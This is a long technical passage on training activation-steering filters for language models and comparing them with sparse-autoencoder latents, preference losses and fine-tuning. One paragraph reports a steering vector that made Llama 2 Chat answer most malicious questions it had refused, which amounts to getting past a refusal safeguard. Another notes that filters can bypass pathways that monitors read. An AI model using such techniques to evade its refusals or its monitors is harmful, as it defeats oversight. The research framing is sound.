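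Even at rank 1, this form includes two of the edits people make to latents. If W equals R, the two terms in h cancel and the filter adds a fixed amount b along its direction. If W is zero, the filter sets the activation's component along that direction to b, whatever its previous value, as clamping does to a latent. Training can produce either of these, or a W that makes the size of the edit depend on some other part of the activation.

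A full linear map, m(h) = Mh + c, can change every direction at once, but it has about 16.8 million weights, which is a lot to fit to a small dataset. A hundred replies of a hundred tokens each give only 10,000 predictions to learn from.

A gate makes the filter act on some inputs only. One simple version is

m(h) = h + g(h)s, with g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

where g is close to 0 on activations the filter should leave alone and close to 1 on those it should change. In the developer's case, w would have to pick out ambiguous requests. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use a gate with half as many numbers for removing a concept. It takes out the activation's component along a vector w only where that component is positive, so w both detects the concept and gives the direction to remove.

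| Form | Formula | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Added vector | h + s | 4,096 |
| Gated vector | h + g(h)s | 8,193 |
| Rank-4 edit | h + R'(Wh + b − Rh) | 32,772 |
| Full linear map | Mh + c | 16,781,312 |

A small neural network can also compute a different vector for each input. *Learning to Steer* (2025) does this for models that process images and text, using a network that passes 4,096 numbers through a layer of 100. But it trains the network to reproduce steering vectors computed beforehand, so the network isn't a filter in the sense used here.

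Small filters can achieve a lot when the model already has the necessary abilities. *ReFT* taught the base version of Llama 2 7B to follow instructions with about a quarter of a million weights spread over several layers. With GPT-4 as the judge, its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 81.9% of comparisons after training on 1,000 examples, and in 85.6% with 64 times as much data. Updating all of the model's weights had given 80.9% in earlier work. Representation fine-tuning did worse on arithmetic, where Llama 7B got 42.6% of problems right, compared with 46.9% using LoRA, which trains low-rank adapters on the model's weights. The paper suggests that an edit made only to the prompt loses its influence over the course of a long worked solution.

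More weights don't reliably give a better filter. In tests by Wu and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B, rank-4 edits at four layers scored 0.77 on the AxBench scale of 0 to 2, compared with 0.66 for a single added vector. On Gemma 3 27B, the rank-4 edits scored 0.13 and the added vector 1.23. They think a longer search for training settings might have helped the larger filters. That is plausible, but anyone who can't run a long search faces the same problem.

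### From the output back to the filter

Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit back through the unembedding matrix and the frozen layers to the filter. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so part of the gradient passes through the layers unchanged. The rest depends on how attention and the feed-forward network would respond to a small change in their input. Attention also carries gradients from later positions back to earlier ones, so the gradient at a word in the question includes that word's effect on the loss at every token of the reply.

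The result is a vector g at each position, pointing in the direction that would raise the loss fastest. When the filter adds a vector s, the training signal for s is the sum of g over the positions where the filter acts, and each step moves s in a direction roughly opposite to that sum.

Edits tend to work best in the middle layers, because very early layers mostly handle individual words and little computation remains after a late layer for an edit to affect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) trained vectors to make the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models seek or avoid a relationship with the user. It tried up to nine layers in each model and found intermediate layers the most effective. On Gemma 2 9B, vectors trained by Wu and colleagues scored 0.79 at layer 20 and 0.58 at layer 31, although the two layers had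 different lists of concepts.

A filter's strength and direction are hard to train together because the slope for each depends on the size of the other. If the filter adds αv, where the number α is the strength and v is the direction, the slope for v is αg and the slope for α is v·g, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to αv. If both start at zero, neither ever changes, and if α starts small, v learns slowly. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that the learning rate for α should grow as √n and the one for v should shrink as 1/√n, where n is the width of the stream. At 4,096 dimensions those factors are 64 and 1/64, each multiplied by a constant that has to be found through trial runs.

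They compared three ways to set the strength on AxBench, using 72 training examples per concept and 500 concepts for each model:

| How the strength is set | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 during training | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Varied at random during training, best value chosen afterwards | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Learned together with the direction | 0.736 | 0.821 |

Choosing the best strength afterwards requires generating hundreds of replies for every new vector. Learning the strength avoids this but still requires trial runs to choose the learning rates, once for each model and layer.

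The filter also doesn't have to act on every token. Bao and colleagues applied it to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, which can still change the reply because later tokens read from those positions through attention. This scored 0.758 and 0.859 on the two models, slightly higher than acting on every token. In a smaller test, acting on the whole prompt put the concept into the replies most strongly but gave lower overall scores, because the replies got worse in other ways.

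### The full objective

A loss for the developer's filter needs to say what should change and what shouldn't. It can have three terms:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p_m(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) + β KL(p ‖ p_m) + γ ‖m(h) − h‖²

The first term is the next-token loss on the target text. Here x is a request, y is the wanted reply of T tokens, and p_m is the model's output distribution with the filter in place. The second term is the KL divergence from the original model's output p, averaged over tokens of text where nothing should change. The third term is the average squared size of the filter's edits. The experimenter sets β and γ.

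The two-coordinate example shows what each term does. The wanted token's logit is 0.3a + 0.4b, and a choice on some other text depends on 0.4a. Suppose both choices start at 50%, the filter is an added vector, and β is 1 and γ is 0.01 when those terms are included.

| Terms in the loss | Vector | Probability of wanted token | KL divergence on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | (2.1, 2.9) | 86% | 0.090 |
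| All three | (0.8, 3.4) | 83% | 0.014 |
| First and second | (0, b), with b growing without limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0 |
| Second and third | (0, 0) | 50% | 0 |

Adding the second term lowers the probability of the wanted token by three percentage points and removes most of the disturbance elsewhere. Leaving out the third term looks harmless in the table because the example has only two texts. In a real model, an activation that far from anything in training would probably disturb a lot of other text that the first two terms don't cover.

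The choice of other text matters as much as its weight in the loss. Encyclopedia articles would do little to stop the developer's filter from making the model ask needless questions, because they contain no requests. Clear requests that resemble the ambiguous ones would do much more. An added vector makes the same change to both kinds of request, so it may be unable to satisfy both loss terms if the two kinds depend on the same directions. A gate can satisfy both terms as long as some direction in the activations distinguishes the two kinds.

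Few published filters use all of this. The objective in *ReFT* has only the first term, and so does the next-token loss in the comparisons by Wu and colleagues and by Bao and colleagues. The damage can be severe. Bao and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on short versions of MMLU and of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, while steering it towards one of 50 unrelated concepts:

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K |
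|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.0% | 93.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt to include the concept | 62.1% | 88.6% |
| Vector at every token | 54.2% | 8.6% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 55.4% | 68.4% |

Some drop in score is unavoidable in this test, because working a concept into a maths solution is distracting. But the written instruction lowered the arithmetic score by less than five points, while the vector at every token lowered it by 84. One likely reason is that the vector disturbs every step of a solution, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. Restricting the vector to four tokens avoided most of the damage but weakened steering on these long prompts (0.49 against 0.64 for the vector at every token). On the larger Qwen2.5 32B, the restricted vector did better on both arithmetic and steering.

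Lowering the strength helps only partly. Bao and colleagues cut the strength of their every-token vectors to 80% and 50% and still found a trade-off between keeping the model's abilities and keeping the concept in place when a user asks the model to drop it. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, measured how far the output distribution drifts as strength increases. For edits to the residual stream, the drift grew quickly while success on the task improved less and less. They also edited attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier positions attention reads from. At the same layer and strength, editing the residual stream changed later activations 10 to 100 times as much as editing queries. Queries may therefore be a better place for a filter when the aim is to change which information the model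 uses, although the edits in this study came from sparse autoencoders rather than from training on the output.

### Learning from preferences

Training a filter on next-token loss raises the probability of everything in the target text. A preference loss instead compares two replies to the same request, one with the wanted behaviour and one without, and favours raising the probability of the first relative to the second.

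Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, adapted such a loss to an added vector and called the method BiPO. For a request q with a wanted reply T and an opposite reply O, training minimises

−log σ( dβ [ log p_v(T|q)/p(T|q) − log p_v(O|q)/p(O|q) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, p is the original model and p_v is the model with dv added. The number d is 1 or −1 at random, so the same vector learns to produce the behaviour when added and its opposite when subtracted. Here β, set to 0.1, controls how far the vector may move the model from its original output.

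At the start, v is zero, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If, with d = 1, the vector raises the log-probability of T by 5 and lowers that of O by 5, the bracket is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. If the two replies have the same length, tone and layout, a change that only favours those qualities raises both log-probabilities, so its effect on the bracket mostly cancels. A weakness of this loss is that it is also 0.31 if the vector lowers the log-probability of T by 5 and that of O by 15, which makes T, the wanted reply, less likely than before.

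On Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the vector for power-seeking raised GPT-4's average rating of that trait from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 4, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 1.20. MMLU accuracy stayed between 45.4% and 46.0% for all four personality traits tested, compared with 45.9% for the original model. Bao and colleagues measured much larger drops in performance, but the two experiments differ in model, behaviour, loss and strength, so we can't tell which of these was responsible. A trait that shows up only when someone asks about it may interfere less with exam questions than an instruction to mention some topic every time.

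BiPO worked badly for the second kind of behaviour. Wu and colleagues compared it with next-token loss and with their own preference loss, RePS, on 72 pairs of replies per concept. All the vectors in this table are single added vectors:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | not tested |
| Next-token loss | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.269 |
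| Instruction in the prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.547 |

They suspect that BiPO fails because it compares the steered model with the original. A reply about programming that brings up the Golden Gate Bridge is extremely unlikely in the original model, so a loss that discourages large departures works against the aim. RePS drops the comparison. For positive steering it uses

Δ = (w/|T|) log p_v(T|q) − (1/|O|) log p_v(O|q)

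and minimises −log σ(Δ), where |T| and |O| are the lengths of the replies in tokens. The weight w is the amount by which the original model prefers O to T in log-probability, or 1 if that is larger. If the original gives O a log-probability of −60 and T one of −100, then w is 40, so unlikely replies get a much stronger push. A second term of the same kind trains the model to prefer O when the gate described earlier removes the vector's direction.

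The advantage of RePS over next-token loss shrinks as models get larger, from 14% on Gemma 2 2B to 3% on Gemma 3 27B. RePS may also have more side effects. When Bao and colleagues used a closely related preference loss to train vectors applied at every token, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on MMLU fell to 41.3%, compared with 54.2% after next-token training. There was no clear difference for vectors applied to only four prompt tokens. A preference loss compares two replies to the same request, so it protects unrelated text no more than next-token loss does. Limiting side effects would require adding the KL term in either case.

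### One training example

An added vector has so few numbers that a single example might be enough to train it. Dunefsky and Cohan reported in 2025 that vectors optimised on one example could control safety-relevant behaviour in language models. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) applied the idea to models that answer questions about images, where hallucination means describing things that aren't there. Adding a vector trained on one example to the activations of all image tokens gave consistent improvements on images and questions not used in training.

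Although training needs only one example, the method finds it by searching a large dataset for a question on which the model's answers vary. The rationale is that a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong lies far from the boundary of its knowledge.

A vector can also overfit to a single example. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work by Subramani and colleagues, who found a separate vector for each of many sentences that made a model reproduce that sentence almost word for word. Next-token loss on a single reply is lowest when the model recites the reply, and a vector of a few thousand numbers is evidently enough to make it do so. Whether a one-example vector generalises therefore depends on what keeps it from reaching that point, such as a small number of training steps or a limit on the vector's length. If phrases from the training reply appear in answers to other questions,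 that is a sign the vector has overfit.

### Learning the style, or hiding the knowledge

More examples don't help if they all share some irrelevant property. Most tokens in a target reply have little to do with the wanted behaviour. If 5 tokens in a reply of 100 mention the concept, an improvement of 0.05 nats on each of the other 95 lowers the loss as much as an improvement of 0.95 nats on each of the 5. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target replies in the AxBench data, so a filter trained on them lowers the loss partly by imitating GPT-4o-mini's writing.

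The developer's filter might learn that replies should be short and end in a question mark. The model would then ask questions about clear requests, and the training loss would not show this. The developer can check for this by training a second filter on ordinary replies by the same writer to the same requests. Whatever both filters change is probably style. Training on pairs of replies by one writer, as in RePS, makes the filter less likely to learn style.

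The format of an answer can also mislead. Cao and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about whether to keep some buried gold secret. They appended "(A)", the greedy option, and added a steering vector computed from such answers. Llama 2 then wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth. A filter trained only to output the letter could likewise learn to prefer "A" without changing the model's advice.

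Filters that suppress something raise a different problem. Wu and colleagues used vectors with negative strength to keep models from following a rule, such as including a telephone number, while the user's message argued for it. Such messages easily got the larger models to ignore a written instruction against following the rule. On Gemma 3 27B, a system prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.28 out of 2, and the vector trained with RePS scored 0.73. The vector has a real advantage because a user can't argue with it, but the score depends only on the output text.

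A result from Cao and colleagues shows that such a score is a poor measure of what the model knows. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every malicious question in their test, but with one vector added, it gave helpful answers to 73% of them. A vector of 4,096 numbers, the same for every question, can't contain all those answers, so the model must have had the information while it was refusing. Subtracting the vector, with the same weights, reduced the success rate of a known attack from 16% to zero.

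Correct answers to indirect questions, or to questions in another language, are signs that the knowledge is still there. A linear probe may also be able to read the answer from activations after the filter. As with edits to latents, removing the filter brings the knowledge back.

### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

A filter can also succeed by using a part of the model that otherwise plays no role in the behaviour. *ReFT* raises this possibility about its own method, which may work by creating new causal pathways or by changing the strength of existing ones.

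Representation fine-tuning grew out of distributed alignment search, a method for finding the directions along which a model represents something. The method runs the model on two sentences, replaces the components of the first sentence's activation along some directions with those from the second, and trains the directions so that the answer changes as expected. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that such a swap can produce the expected change for the wrong reason, and called this an interpretability illusion.

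Take an activation with two coordinates. Let a be 1 in sentences about Texas and −1 in sentences about California, but suppose that no later layer uses it. Let b be zero in all of these sentences, although the later layers would answer "Austin" if it were positive and "Sacramento" if it were negative. The model's real mechanism lies somewhere else. Now swap the Texas sentence's position into the California sentence:

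| Direction swapped | California activation before | After | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | None |
| b only | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | None |
| Halfway between a and b | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | Pushes it towards "Austin" |

Neither coordinate transmits the state to the answer, but the direction halfway between them seems to. A swap along that direction turns the difference in a into a change in b, which then affects the answer in a way it never does in these sentences without the swap. The reverse swap works just as well. Training would find this direction because it selects only for swaps that change the answer.

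In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had worked on distributed alignment search, objected that this definition also counts some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the swaps. Their reply limits what one can conclude from the definition alone, but the arithmetic above still holds, so a successful swap needs a further check before anyone treats its direction as one the model itself uses.

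Whether the model already used b is partly a practical question for a filter. It may not matter to a developer who only wants the right output, but it does matter if b has an effect in other text, or if she relies on a monitor that reads the model's usual mechanism. An unusual pathway may involve activations outside their normal range, as b is here, so it makes sense to record how far each edited activation lies from those of ordinary text along the filter's directions.

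The direction of a successful filter is weak evidence about the original model, even when nothing looks unusual. Bao and colleagues found that, for the same behaviour, the best direction for a vector applied to every token differs from the best direction for one applied to a few prompt tokens. At most one of these could be the direction in which the model represents the concept, and the loss doesn't show which one, if either, is.

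In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues used artificial data with known factors. They trained a small bottleneck layer to reconstruct its input and predict a behaviour that depended on two of these factors. In the simplest version of the test, the bottleneck held all the information about the factors, with a score of 1.0, but its two outputs had an average correlation of only 0.60 with them. Each output mixed the factors, and the mixture predicted the behaviour as well as separate factors would have. Adding the assumption that some changes in behaviour require a change in only one factor raised the correlation to 0.99. Nobody knows the true factors in a real language model, so the assumption can't be checked directly there.

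Running the model without the filter gives better evidence. If the model itself uses the filter's direction, an activation's position along that direction should predict when the model will ask a clarifying question unprompted, and removing the direction should make those questions less frequent. Training doesn't optimize for either result, so a filter can pass every test of its behaviour even if neither prediction holds.

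## Choosing between the two, and combining them

The developer who wants her model to ask clarifying questions could train a filter, edit a latent, put an instruction in the prompt, or fine-tune the model's own weights. Several studies compare some of these methods on the same task. In most of these studies, the researchers named the target behaviour in advance, so the results are more useful for choosing how to change a model than for finding out what it does.

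### The AxBench ranking

Many of the steering scores in earlier sections come from *AxBench* (2025), which began as a direct comparison of latents with other methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues took lists of 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents and tried to make the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat models work each concept into their replies. Methods that need training data received 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Each method then steered the model on ten ordinary instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the final score.

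The concept, instruction and fluency ratings are each 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. In one example from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a model with a strengthened latent for alcohol correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir" and then warned the user to drink responsibly. It scored 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the others, giving an overall score of 1.5. In another, a model with a strengthened latent for China responded to a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. The reply strongly expressed the concept but didn't answer the question, so its overall score was zero.

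| Method | Average AxBench score |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Trained low-rank edits at several layers | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights (2B model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| Trained rank-1 edit | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Latent whose label is the concept | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.157 |
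| Single vector trained on next-token loss | 0.026 |

One filter comes second in this table and another, the single vector, comes last. The single vector did badly mainly because it was trained at a fixed strength. With the better settings described earlier, on the 9-billion-parameter model at layer 20, the trained vector scored 0.788 and the latents that Arad and colleagues selected scored 0.546. The written instruction scored higher than both, at 1.075.

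Every concept in AxBench came from the label of some latent, which helps the autoencoder because it always has a candidate latent. It might have none for a concept that a user supplies. The labels may also hurt the autoencoder, because they describe the text that activates a latent, which may differ from the text that steering with the latent produces. AxBench also doesn't measure how steering affects unrelated abilities, so the vectors that wrecked Gemma's arithmetic in the tests by Bao and colleagues could still score well.

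### Better labels for latents

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that latents are better than AxBench's results suggest. They used topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, instead of labels written by a language model. They treated each latent as a detector, flagging a post if the latent was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, and then looked for the tag that best matched the flagged posts.

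To score a match, they used a variant of F1, a standard measure that takes account of both false alarms and missed cases:

score = 2TP / (2TP + c FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts that the latent flags, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. In ordinary F1, c is 1. In theirs, c depends on how common the tag is, and it is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts. Suppose 100 posts out of 10,000 have the tag "baseball", and two latents are candidates:

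| Tagged posts flagged | False alarms | Ordinary F1 | Score with c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 90 | 60 | 0.72 | 0.23 |

Ordinary F1 hardly distinguishes the two, while the stricter score clearly prefers the first. Such a latent tends to be active when baseball is the main subject and not when someone mentions it in passing. (Ordinary F1 also worked in a later run, possibly because by then they required at least 50 posts per tag.)

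They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, leaving out latents that hardly affected the output. Then they clamped each latent at 20 different strengths on Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the average score was about the same as AxBench's score for LoRA, roughly 0.6 on this model, but prompting still did better.

This is a large improvement on 0.165, but some of it comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags than on AxBench's concepts, probably because "baseball" is simpler than the average Neuronpedia label. The LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, so these results don't compare LoRA and latents on the same list. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that they chose the strength separately for each latent while AxBench used one value for all, but AxBench's own text describes a separate choice for each concept.

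Easier concepts can't fully explain the result, though. When Jørgensen and Hansen put the original Neuronpedia labels back on the latents they had selected, these latents still steered better than random ones. So their procedure finds latents that are better for steering, regardless of their labels. It worked at layer 32 and at layer 17, which they had not used for tuning, but it failed on Llama 3.1 8B.

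The result seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing latents with labelled examples made no difference. The two probably differ because AxBench required a latent for each of its concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched all combinations of latents and tags and kept the best 50. Their test shows that a dictionary contains many latents that steer well, but it doesn't guarantee that a developer will find one for a particular behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "*controlled* damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research, where a successful edit helps to confirm a latent's label.

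### Latents against activation differences

A steering vector made by subtracting average activations is the alternative to a latent that takes the least compute. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared the two on Gemma 2 models. To find a latent for a behaviour, Xie ran the model on prompts with and without an instruction, listed the most active latents at the last token, and removed those that appeared on both lists, because the strongest latents were often the same in both cases and unrelated to the instruction.

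On formatting tasks, the chat model got no instruction about the format unless stated otherwise:

| Task | Activation difference | Best single latent | Text added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in JSON, a structured data format | 97.6% | 43.9% | 67.1% (the word "JSON") |
| Answer in lower case | 95.6% | 92.2% | 80.0% (an instruction) |
| Answer in capitals | 65.5% | 81.6% | 70.1% (an instruction) |

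Neuronpedia's label for the latent that produced capitals describes rules and conditions in user agreements. Such agreements contain a lot of capitals, but a search for "upper case" would not have found the latent. When the task was to include or avoid a particular word, the active latents were almost identical with and without the instruction, so there was no latent to choose.

Xie also tested whether steering makes a base model solve maths problems step by step. A constant push made the model repeat "Since" over and over, so Xie reduced the strength with each token t:

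α(t) = α / (1 + ωt)^k

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 on the first token, 50 on the third and about 3 on the ninth. The results for Gemma 2 9B on two sets of word problems were:

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.4% | 64.7% |
| Activation difference | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| The word "First" added to the prompt | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| Single latent | 52.2% | 70.8% |
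| The word "to" added to the prompt | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 69.7% | 80.6% |

Xie says that latents beat activation differences at mathematical reasoning, which is true of most of the datasets but not of GSM8K with this model. More strikingly, each kind of steering did almost exactly as well as adding a single word. The vector seems to get the model to start its answer in a certain way, after which the model continues normally. Small differences mean little because the latent's two figures come from different values of k and the scoring accepts the right number anywhere in the answer.

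This comparison suggests a useful check for filters, although neither method here is a filter, since nobody trained the vector on the model's output. If a trained vector always makes the model begin with the same word, the developer should try adding that word to the prompt.

### A task with known features

Latents have matched supervised directions on at least one task, indirect object identification. In this task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". Researchers have studied the task thoroughly and know which properties matter: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and their order.

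*SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* describes how to build a supervised dictionary from these properties to estimate the best an autoencoder could do. The direction for each value of a property is the average activation over all sentences with that value, minus the overall average. Changing Anna to Mary in the model's activations means subtracting Anna's direction and adding Mary's. The autoencoder has to make the same change by removing a few latents and adding a few others.

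Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering*, ran this test on the original, gated and TopK autoencoders and found that their latents could match the supervised directions. This is encouraging because the autoencoders were trained without the labels, but the task is very narrow. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, autoencoders trained on text from the task do better in such tests than general ones. Choosing that text is a kind of supervision, because the experimenter already knows what the autoencoder will be used for.

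Like the other comparisons, this one can't measure how well a method finds something unexpected. The auditing experiments described earlier come closer to testing that, and sparse autoencoders had mixed results in them.

### Keeping regular expressions out of code

In 2024, latents worked better than several simpler methods on a practical problem. The company Benchify used language models to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to find bugs. It didn't want the tests to contain regular expressions (compact codes for patterns of text, such as "three digits followed by a letter"). When it changed its long instructions to prevent this, the model began to break other rules. It had also tried asking a second model to rewrite the answers.

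The researchers first trained autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layers 8, 10 and 12. According to the model card, *sieve coding* (Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, 2024), training used a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions and took about nine hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. They then identified latents active on regular expressions. As the model generated text, their code calculated these latents' activations and moved the residual stream along the decoder directions by a corresponding amount, leaving it unchanged where the latents were inactive.

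They also trained linear probes on examples they had put together themselves, and used the probes' directions for detection and steering. Marks reports in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that latents did better than all of these baselines. He thinks this was because it was hard to collect examples that isolated regular expressions from everything else about the code, and because editing latents had fewer side effects.

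The first reason somewhat surprised him, because collecting such examples seemed more annoying than fundamentally difficult. He thought there was about a 30% chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their probe data. He was more surprised that latents allowed finer control than a prompt. He guessed that larger models would follow the long instructions without help, which would make this a problem of small models, although large ones might still have similar problems.

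The comparison also left out a simple baseline. Software can detect a regular expression in finished code, so Benchify could discard any answer that contains one and try again. If one answer in ten fails, this takes 1.1 attempts on average. With 20 independent rules, each broken 10% of the time, it takes 8.2, so the method becomes inefficient when there are many rules. The researchers agreed that retrying was a strong baseline they had not considered. At the time, Benchify had not put the latent edit into production.

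None of the baselines Marks lists was a filter trained on the model's output. To train one, the researchers would have needed requests for fuzz tests, paired with good answers that avoid regular expressions. They could have generated these automatically by sampling many answers from the model, discarding those with a regular expression, and running the rest to see whether they work. Using the model's own answers would also have kept the filter from learning another writer's style.

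The training data should also include coding tasks where a regular expression is the right tool, with a KL term to keep the model's answers to those tasks unchanged. A gated vector at a middle layer would be a sensible first attempt. A preference loss may work better than next-token loss, because most tokens in a program have nothing to do with regular expressions.

A filter might also act earlier than a latent. The model often commits to a regular expression several lines before writing it, for example by leaving out the code that another solution would need. The loss on the later lines also trains the filter at these earlier positions, while a latent that responds to regular expressions may become active only after the model has committed to using one.

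The same tests apply to both methods:

- How often do regular expressions still appear, including through less common libraries that a simple search would miss?
- Do the fuzz tests still run and find bugs?
- Does the model still follow the other rules in the prompt?
- Can it still write a regular expression when a different user asks for one?

One should also look at code where a regular expression appeared but the latents chosen for the latent edit were inactive, and measure how much the filter changes ordinary code.

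### A trained vector made of latents

One way to combine the two methods is to train a vector that can only use the directions of a few chosen latents:

s = Σ aᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ are the decoder directions and aᵢ are the amounts to be trained. SAE-SSV, a method from 2025, takes roughly this approach, using labelled examples to pick a small set of latents and then training a steering vector within the space they span. With 30 latents, training sets 30 numbers instead of 4,096, which leaves much less room for learning accidental patterns.

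In the two-coordinate example, the latent with direction C = (0.6, 0.8) had to increase by 3.125 to raise the wanted logit by 1, which also raised a logit on other text by 0.75. If the vector can also use A = (1, 0), it can add 3.125 of C and subtract 1.875 of A to give (0, 2.5), which has the same wanted effect without the side effect. Training on a downstream loss that includes the other text can find this mixture of the two directions learned with reconstruction loss.

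The drawback of this restriction is that the vector can't represent anything the chosen latents lack. *Making Linear Probes Interpretable*, which builds probes from latents in a similar way, reports that the method failed to tell American cars from Chinese ones because the autoencoder had not learned a suitable feature. A plain probe or filter doesn't have this problem.

### One latent with a guaranteed label

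Another approach adds the label to the autoencoder's own training. SCAR, a method from 2024, reserves one latent for a concept such as toxic language. In simplified form, leaving out the pressure towards sparsity, the loss is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² − [ y log σ(z) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z)) ]

where z is the reserved latent's value before its non-linear function, y is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if not, and σ is the logistic function. The second part is the usual loss for a classifier. It makes the latent a detector for the concept, while the reconstruction loss makes its decoder direction useful for rebuilding the activation. Nobody then has to search for the latent or guess its name.

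The labels only train the latent to detect the concept, though. Neither part of the loss measures how changing the latent affects the model's output. That needs a separate test, because a latent can recognise a word without producing it, as the earlier "primary" latent did.

### Latents as a constraint on fine-tuning

Latents can also limit what a model learns while its own weights change. Yin and colleagues do this in preference training by penalising changes in the strongest latents. Such a penalty protects only what the latents represent, so it does not penalise changes in the error term.

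kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, use latents to block particular concepts. Their method, CAFT, addresses cases such as emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. A researcher looks for directions that stand for unwanted concepts, such as violence or illegal activity, and removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning:

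h′ = h − VV′h

The columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the unwanted directions. While these directions are removed, changes along them don't affect the later layers, so the loss has no gradient along them and the model has to fit the data another way. After training, the researcher stops removing these directions and uses the model normally.

One method found the directions with sparse autoencoders. The other applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the differences between activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods reduced misalignment while the models still learned to write insecure code. Principal component analysis did better, reducing misalignment by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and by a factor of 6 in a Mistral model with 24 billion.

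Latents did better on multiple-choice tasks where all the training data contained a misleading clue, such as the link between gender and profession. In some of these tasks, accuracy on questions that reversed the clue rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. The method failed when the researchers had to separate two related grammatical concepts, because they couldn't find clean directions for each.

CAFT is attractive when a developer can't produce or recognise examples of the bad behaviour on other questions, because it doesn't need them. When she can, kh4dien and colleagues expect training on examples of good behaviour to work better. With CAFT, the model might also learn the same bad behaviour through directions that weren't blocked, or learn some other unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to block.

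A reader commented that work on "persona vectors" does the opposite and gets similar results. It adds the unwanted direction during training, so the model doesn't need to learn it. Both methods remove the benefit of learning the concept, because the first makes the concept useless and the second already supplies it.

A simpler combination is to use latents to inspect the filter's training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an autoencoder to find accidental patterns in their training examples, and note that their linear probes might otherwise have learned them. They think they could have found the patterns without it, given more time. The developer could inspect her filter's examples the same way, for instance by checking which latents activate differently on ambiguous and clear requests.

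### Explaining a filter with a dictionary

If a filter works well but nobody knows why, a dictionary might show which features it changes. The obvious method, running the filter's vector s through the encoder to see which latents become active, has two problems that Mayne, Yang and Mahdi pointed out in 2024. A steering vector doesn't resemble the activations that the autoencoder was trained on, and it may include negative amounts of some features, which the encoder can't output.

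The careless vector from the two-coordinate example, (−3, 2.5), shows the second problem. Suppose the encoder uses the directions A, B and C, has no biases and keeps only the strongest latent. The values are −3 for A, 2.5 for B and 0.2 for C, and ReLU turns the −3 into zero. The explanation is therefore "2.5 of B", or (0, 2.5). This rebuilt vector has the same effect on the wanted logit as the filter does, so even testing it would seem to confirm the explanation. But the explanation leaves out the −3 of A, which did all the harm on other text.

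A better way is to run the encoder on real activations, with and without the filter, and compare the latents. The activations then look more like the training data, and a reduction in a latent appears as a drop from its usual value. This still misses reductions in features that were already inactive. One can also fit s directly as a sum of decoder directions with positive or negative coefficients. In both cases, it's important to report how much of the vector remains unexplained.

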